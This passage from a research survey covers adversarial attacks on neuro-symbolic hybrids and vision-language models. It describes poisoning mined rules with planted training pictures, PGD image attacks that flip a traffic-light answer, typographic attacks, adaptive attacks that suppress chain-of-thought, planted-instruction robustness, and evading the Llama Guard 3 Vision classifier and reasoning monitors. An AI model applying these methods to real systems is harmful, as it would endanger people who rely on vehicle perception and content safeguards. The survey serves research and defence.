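More training pictures of the same kind would not help, because a model with this shortcut can classify even an exhaustive training set perfectly (*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, 2023). *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that labels for the final answers are not generally enough to identify the right concepts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) attributes this to symmetry in the rules, such as the interchangeable roles of pedestrians and red lights. Some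 tasks have less symmetry. For example, a network that learns digits from sums has to read a pair of zeros correctly, because no other pair of digits adds up to 0.

Shortcuts weaken several of the arguments for adding knowledge. If a network uses its "red light" output for pedestrians as well as red lights, an attacker can make the car go by suppressing that one output, so the extra "pedestrian" detector doesn't give the attacker more to fool. Proofs about the system can also mislead. Marconato and colleagues note that a designer might think they have verified that a car always stops for pedestrians, when the proof covers only whatever turns on the output called "pedestrian".

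The evidence that shortcuts make a system easier to attack is weaker. On Pathfinder, attacks removed 97 to 99% of the hybrids' accuracy and 71% of the neural model's, and Richards and colleagues link the difference to the shortcut. This is plausible because the attacker only had to switch one dot. But they had no hybrid without the shortcut for comparison. The hybrids for leaves and speech were also more vulnerable than the neural models, even though no shortcut was reported for them.

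The most direct remedy is to label the concepts themselves in some of the training pictures. KEMLP's detectors for borders and symbols had their own labels, which should make this problem less likely. It is less clear whether CARE's "tail" detector avoids the problem, because it learned from one label for each kind of animal. Marconato and colleagues describe several remedies that need less labelling, including training on more than one task at once, but they consider finding an effective one an open problem. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) name two major challenges for the field, which are matching the meanings used by the neural and symbolic parts and handling the amount of computation required.

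### Attacks on the knowledge itself

All the attacks described so far leave the rules unchanged. *Measuring Trustworthiness in Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2023) argues that hybrids can have robustness and safety problems from both their neural and their symbolic sides. Knowledge bases built by hand may be incomplete or wrong, and programs that extract rules from data can introduce other errors. The paper calls for tests of how stable a system remains when someone alters its knowledge. It also recommends comparing differently written versions of the same knowledge, since some methods may give different results for each. This could happen with the fuzzy logic described earlier, in which "A or A" can be truer than "A".

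Parmar (2026) treats these weaknesses as openings for an attacker. According to *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, Parmar argues that hybrids are not inherently safe and could be attacked through the perception network, the stored knowledge, the reasoning, the data, or the software that coordinates the parts. The argument does not include experiments on how established hybrids behave under these attacks.

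LogicDef weights each mined rule according to its precision on the training pictures, so an attacker could use those pictures to plant a false rule. Suppose an attacker contributes 20 pictures in which an object with a small purple tag is labelled a cat. If nothing else in the collection has such a tag, the rule "something with a purple tag is a cat" is right every time. If LogicDef adopted it with full confidence, the rule would outweigh a correct rule with a confidence of 0.9 by a factor of about $e^2$, or 7. The attacker could then put a purple tag on a train to push LogicDef towards "cat", without having to fool the network that recognises tags. "Cat" would still have to be among the 15 classes that LogicDef considers, so the attacker might need to alter the train's appearance too.

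An attacker could also alter the file that connects the network to the program. If they swapped the names of the pedestrian and red-light outputs, every picture of a pedestrian would reach the rules as a red light. Neither the network's weights nor the rules would change.

Someone who reads the rule about purple tags can delete it, which is harder to do with a backdoor in a network's weights. But inspecting a system with as many rules as CARE takes time, and a careful attacker would plant a rule that sounds reasonable.

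## Language models as the source of common sense

Every rule in the systems described so far came from a person, a database or a program that mined annotated pictures. A vision-language model learns most of its everyday knowledge from the text and captioned pictures in its training data. Mahmud and colleagues gave several of these models a picture of a cat with perked ears, and all of them produced descriptions in which something had caught the cat's attention, although nobody had entered a rule about cats' ears. If small perturbations fooled vision networks mainly because the networks lacked such knowledge, these models should be much harder to fool.

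### From pixels to words

An image encoder divides the picture into small squares and turns each one into a list of numbers. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 14 by 14, gives 256 lists. A learned projection then converts each list into the form of a token, the unit in which a language model handles text (usually a word or part of one). The language model receives the image tokens together with the tokens of the question and writes its answer one token at a time. The probability of the $k$-th token of the answer is

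$$P\big(w_k \mid Wv_1(x),\dots,Wv_n(x),\;t,\;w_1,\dots,w_{k-1}\big)$$

where $x$ is the picture, $v_i(x)$ is the encoder's list for square $i$, $W$ is the projection and $t$ is the question.

The pixels affect this formula only through the encoder's lists. If an attack on a picture of a red traffic light makes the lists resemble those for a green one, the language model has no other source of information about the colour. Its knowledge that red means stop is intact but doesn't help. Earlier words in the answer also influence later ones, so a model that starts by describing the wrong object will go on to reason about that object.

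Some designs replace the projection with layers that give the language model repeated access to the encoder's output, but the model still never receives the pixels. In both designs, an attacker who has the weights can trace gradients from a word in the answer back to the picture, so PGD works much as it does on a classifier. Many models also share an encoder, so an attack on one may transfer to others. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two open models that researchers often test, both use CLIP, which was trained to match 400 million pictures from the internet with their captions.

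### Attacks on the picture

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, published in January 2026, demonstrates a white-box attack on PaliGemma 2, a small open model. Given the original picture of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?", the model answered "stop". The attacker knew the question but could change only the picture.

A language model gives every next token a score, and the difference between two scores determines how much more probable one token is than the other. The attack used PGD to raise the score of "go" relative to "stop". After four steps, "stop" scored 13.1 and "go" 11.8, so "stop" was still almost four times as probable. After eight steps, "go" led by 4.2, and after 20 steps by 8.1, which made it about 3,400 times as probable.

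The same method made the model output "eject". Unlike a classifier with two labels, a language model can output any word it has a token for, so the rest of the system has to handle answers like this one.

NVIDIA also confined the attack to a white square, to imitate a sticker. This patch worked only when placed in exactly the right position, to the pixel, so a printed version would probably fail. An attacker could make it more robust by randomly moving, rotating and brightening the picture during optimisation. Exact placement is easier on a computer screen, where an advertisement might occupy a fixed part of the screenshot that an AI agent reads. The demonstration used one picture and one question, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed.

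In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used white-box PGD under the $\ell_\infty$ norm to attack two models on 500 questions from VQA v2. LLaVA-1.5 connects its image encoder to the language model with a simple projection. Llama 3.2 Vision has a larger encoder, connects it to the language model through extra layers, and was trained on about six billion captioned images.

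| Perturbation budget | LLaVA-1.5 | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama was the more robust of the two models, particularly at large attack budgets, because it lost fewer points of accuracy. But it lost more points at 8/255 (9.8 against 8.4), and it lost a larger share of the questions it could answer without an attack at 2/255, 8/255 and 16/255. Its starting accuracy is also in doubt because it differs from the 75.2% that Meta reports for the model on these questions. The researchers suspect that their prompt format or image processing caused the difference.

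The attack also seems to have been weak. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so a thorough attack should never do worse with a larger budget, yet Llama answered more questions correctly at 128/255 than at 8/255. LLaVA still got half the answers right at 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the whole picture. Guessing can account for some of those correct answers, but probably not all of them. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) lists a harsher evaluation in which a version of LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.0% on questions from the same collection at a budget of 4/255. That figure is the better guide to how an undefended model fares against a determined white-box attacker.

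### Words in the picture

Vision-language models can also read text in images, so an attacker can fool them without using gradients. Captions on the web often repeat the words visible in a picture, so an encoder trained on captions learns to rely on those words. If a cat has a label reading "dog" stuck to it, a person sees a cat with an odd label, but the encoder may respond mainly to the word.

CLIP and similar encoders name an object by comparing the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and choosing the closest. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on unusual inputs, including 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading printed or handwritten labels attached. Versions of CLIP with adversarial training classified only 31.6% of these photographs correctly, fewer than ordinary CLIP. SigLIP2, a newer encoder, did best on nearly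 all the tests.

Heat maps of the regions that influenced each answer showed CLIP's attention moving from the object to the text. Adversarial training spread the attention more evenly but did not remove the dependence on text. SigLIP2 and BLIP2, a model with a language component, relied on the words less when the object was clearly visible. This resembles common-sense reasoning, since a label is useful evidence about the contents of a closed box but not about a cat in full view.

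Another test measured how well the models handle odd scenes. A search program varied the wording of prompts for an image generator, such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day", and kept the prompts whose pictures most often fooled a classifier. CLIP named the animal correctly in 38.25% of the resulting pictures. People easily recognize a green dog, so broad training on captions had not made CLIP as tolerant of exceptions as people are. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that an older network misclassifies, the adversarially trained versions scored 34.17%, again below ordinary CLIP.

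These tests did not use optimised pixel changes, so the results do not contradict adversarial training's gains against small perturbations. But they show that those gains may come with new weaknesses. Jia and colleagues mostly tested encoders with small added components, and a complete model might correct some of the errors when its language model processes the whole scene.

### Reasoning before answering

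Chain of thought is a method in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which gives it more opportunity to use its knowledge. It might note an animal's ears and whiskers before considering the label. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, tested whether this makes attacks harder. One of their two sets of multiple-choice questions, A-OKVQA, requires common sense about the scene.

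They began with a white-box attack that tried only to change the letter of the chosen answer. Reasoning helped against it. They then designed an adaptive attack, which also pushes the model to skip the reasoning:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \mathrm{CE}(a,\,a_{\text{clean}})-\mathrm{CE}(t,\,t_{\text{target}})$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when two outputs disagree. The first term moves the chosen letter $a$ away from the letter chosen for the clean picture. The second moves the text $t$ towards a template, $t_{\text{target}}$, that states an answer immediately and then ends. The table gives accuracy on A-OKVQA.

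| Model | No reasoning, answer attack | Reasoning, answer attack | Reasoning, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (7B) | 0.76% | 16.06% | 2.87% |
| MiniGPT-4 (13B) | 1.45% | 17.97% | 10.53% |
| OpenFlamingo | 3.52% | 11.14% | 4.95% |
| LLaVA | 0.74% | 36.22% | 12.02% |

The researchers tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly with reasoning on the clean picture. This somewhat favours reasoning, since some models got many of these questions wrong without it, even on the clean picture. The selection matters least for LLaVA, which answered 92.21% of its questions correctly on clean pictures without reasoning. Its accuracy under attack rose to 36.22% with reasoning, and the adaptive attack removed about two-thirds of that gain.

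The first attack did not target the model's reasoning, but the reasoning usually changed to support the wrong answer. When the attack succeeded, the stated reasons changed in 84 to 100% of cases, depending on the model. In one example, the model described a panda's black eye patches as a monkey's sunglasses and then chose the answer that fitted a monkey. The predicted bird attributes in the experiments by Gulshad and colleagues also changed to support the wrong answer.

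These models wrote out reasons because the prompt asked them to. OpenAI's o1 models learned to reason at length through further training, and can use more or less computation on each question. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks' success rate fell towards zero in many text tasks as these models reasoned longer. In one such task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The researchers had not trained the models on these attacks.

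Images were a harder case. The researchers gave a version of o1 with vision a list of labels and asked it to classify pictures from Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs with perturbations of up to 16/255. Other researchers had made the perturbations in 2023, using substitute models, to fool Google's Bard. More computation improved accuracy, but according to McDonald and colleagues, the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39%. An attack counted as successful whenever the model gave a wrong label, even if it would have made the same mistake without the attack. Accuracy on the clean versions also rose, so part of the seven-point drop may reflect better classification in general.

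Zaremba and colleagues did not adapt the image attack to o1, and an attacker who targeted o1 directly would probably do better. They did test an adaptive text attack, a prompt meant to shorten the model's reasoning, which worked better on the smaller o1-mini than on o1-preview. They point out that a monitor could flag unusually short reasoning. Such a monitor might also detect Wang, Han and colleagues' image attack.

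Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the text experiments on 12 open models. As the limit on reasoning rose from 100 tokens to 16,000, the share of instructions planted in its input that one model ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. But the result reversed when the researchers checked the reasoning itself for forbidden content. On that measure, another model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%.

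They explain the reversal by counting opportunities for error. If every token carries at least a probability $p$ of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token among $L$ is at least

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

When $p$ is one in 10,000, this probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The measure is strict because it counts a failure even if the final answer is correct. It matters most when the model acts while it reasons, for example by calling another program. Wu and colleagues used no images, but an agent that misreads a screenshot could likewise take a harmful action before it reaches its answer.

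### Separating the encoder from the reasoning

An attack that corrupts the encoder's output leaves little usable information for longer reasoning. McDonald and colleagues therefore predicted that extra computation would help most in models trained on similar attacks. They compared the ordinary LLaVA-1.5 with two other versions, FARE and Delta2. FARE replaces the encoder with one that received light adversarial training at 2/255. Delta2 received adversarial training at 8/255 both when its encoder learned from web pictures and when the full model learned to follow instructions.

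The table gives accuracy on the Attack-Bard pictures, with and without chain of thought. The two large models at the bottom chose among 1,000 labels and the others among 30, so the two groups' accuracies are not directly comparable.

| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, reasoning | Attacked, direct | Attacked, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
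| Delta2 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (90B) | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72B) | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The comparison between LLaVA-1.5 and FARE is the most informative because FARE changes the encoder but leaves the language model and its everyday knowledge unchanged. Without chain-of-thought reasoning, FARE was 18 points more accurate than LLaVA-1.5 under attack and eight points less accurate on clean pictures. Chain of thought raised accuracy under attack by 6.5 points for LLaVA-1.5, 9.5 for FARE and 11 for Delta2.

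The pattern fits the prediction, but this test provides only modest evidence for it. With 200 pictures, the difference between a gain of 6.5 points and one of 9.5 is six pictures. The paper reports no significant benefit for the ordinary LLaVA or for Qwen because their $p$-values, 0.042 and 0.013, were above its limit of 0.01. Under the more common limit of 0.05, both improvements would be significant. It is safer to conclude that reasoning helped the ordinary models a little than that it did not help them.

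The larger models showed no visible advantage in robustness. The two large models lost 36.5 and 44 points to the attack when they answered directly, although their longer list of labels may explain part of the loss. Fox and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, which also found that neither a larger language model nor a higher-resolution encoder improved robustness. Larger language models usually have more everyday knowledge, so this is some evidence against relying on knowledge alone. Adding context and task instructions to the prompt helped slightly in some of that study's settings.

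In another experiment, McDonald and colleagues used separate models for seeing and reasoning. Each version of LLaVA described an attacked picture, and a text model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose a label from the description alone. One picture showed an American coot, a black water bird. The ordinary LLaVA described an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" however long it reasoned. The FARE version described a black duck, and Claude answered "drake". The Delta2 version described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude answered "redshank" after brief reasoning but "American coot" after long reasoning. Across the whole set of pictures, extra reasoning gave no benefit when the descriptions came from the ordinary LLaVA.

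They also tested a reasoning model, InternVL 3.5, with and without light adversarial training of its encoder. Only the adversarially trained version gained significantly from thousands of tokens of reasoning. Both versions had the knowledge that weevils have snouts, but only the adversarially trained one could find the snout in a picture of a weevil. It mentioned the snout 28 times and answered correctly, while the original version mentioned it four times, concluded that there was none, and answered incorrectly.

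All these pictures came from attacks on other models. For a white-box test, McDonald and colleagues asked the model about the colour, shape or texture of an object in each of four pictures while PGD pushed it towards a wrong answer. The prompt could also state the right answer, such as that the ball was round, and tell the model to follow the text if it conflicted with the picture. They measured how many steps the attack needed as they repeated the statement up to five times.

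| Model and budget | Steps needed, no statement | Steps needed, five repeats |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| FARE, 16/255 | 18.8 | 27.2 |
| Delta2, 16/255 | Over 100 | Over 100 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE, 64/255 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2, 64/255 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

This is an unusually direct test of supplied knowledge, because the prompt contained the fact the attacker wanted the model to get wrong. Including that fact delayed the attack on the ordinary LLaVA by about one step. The delay for Delta2 was much longer, but an attacker can run more steps. At 64/255, the successful attacks on Delta2 also made the ball look more like a cube. If a person would also say the object looks like a cube, the picture is no longer an adversarial example.

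Telling a model to ignore text in the picture worked no better. McDonald and colleagues wrote an insult on a photograph of baseball players and used PGD at 16/255 to make the models repeat it. An instruction to describe only the non-text parts helped none of the three versions on its own. It made the attack harder on Delta2 when the researchers also wrote the start of a correct answer for the model to continue.

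The models in these experiments are older than the reasoning models of 2026, which may well classify the Attack-Bard pictures better. But the perturbations in those pictures were fixed in 2023, so a higher score would not show how well a new model resists an attack designed against it.

### Checking another detector's output

A designer could leave the main detector unchanged and use a vision-language model to check it. If the detector reports a speed-limit sign, the system could ask the model what sign is in the picture and raise an alarm if the answers differ. It could also ask whether anything looks out of place, such as a sticker on the sign or a speed limit posted where a stop sign would normally be. The designer would not need to write rules about shapes or junctions, and the same checker could handle objects the designer had not thought of.

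An attack on the detector alone would often fail to mislead such a checker. To avoid an alarm, the attacker needs both models to accept the same false label, which is harder than causing any error in each. But the Attack-Bard results show that perturbations can cause errors in models the attacker never had access to. Fox and colleagues cite attack success rates of 22% on Bard, 26% on Bing Chat, 45% on GPT-4V and 86% on ERNIE Bot. The risk is probably greater if the detector and the checker use the same encoder.

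An informed attacker would target both models at once. The method in NVIDIA's demonstration needs little change to do this, because a checker's "yes" or "no" answer is another choice between two tokens.

Meta tested a related checker, Llama Guard 3 Vision, under direct attack. This vision-language model decides whether a conversation involving a picture is harmful. According to Fox and colleagues, PGD at 8/255 raised the share of harmful content it misclassified from 21% to 70%. Meta recommended adversarial training before deployment. Judging harmful content is a different task from recognising road signs, but in both cases the attack reaches the checker through an image encoder. The tests of CADAR, the augmented-reality checker, are less informative here because the attacks targeted the wearer rather than the model.

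Patches are easier for a checker to handle. A patch is visible, so the model can report it even if it cannot identify the original sign. The attacker also has to fool both networks with one pattern that keeps working as distance and light change, and NVIDIA's patch failed if it moved by a pixel. Checking several camera frames with differently worded questions would make the attack harder still, though an attacker could optimise over many frames and questions too.

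However, a checker that can read text gives the attacker something new to exploit. A sticker with the words "speed limit 80" might not affect a conventional detector but might influence the vision-language model, and an attacker could combine it with a pattern that fools the detector.
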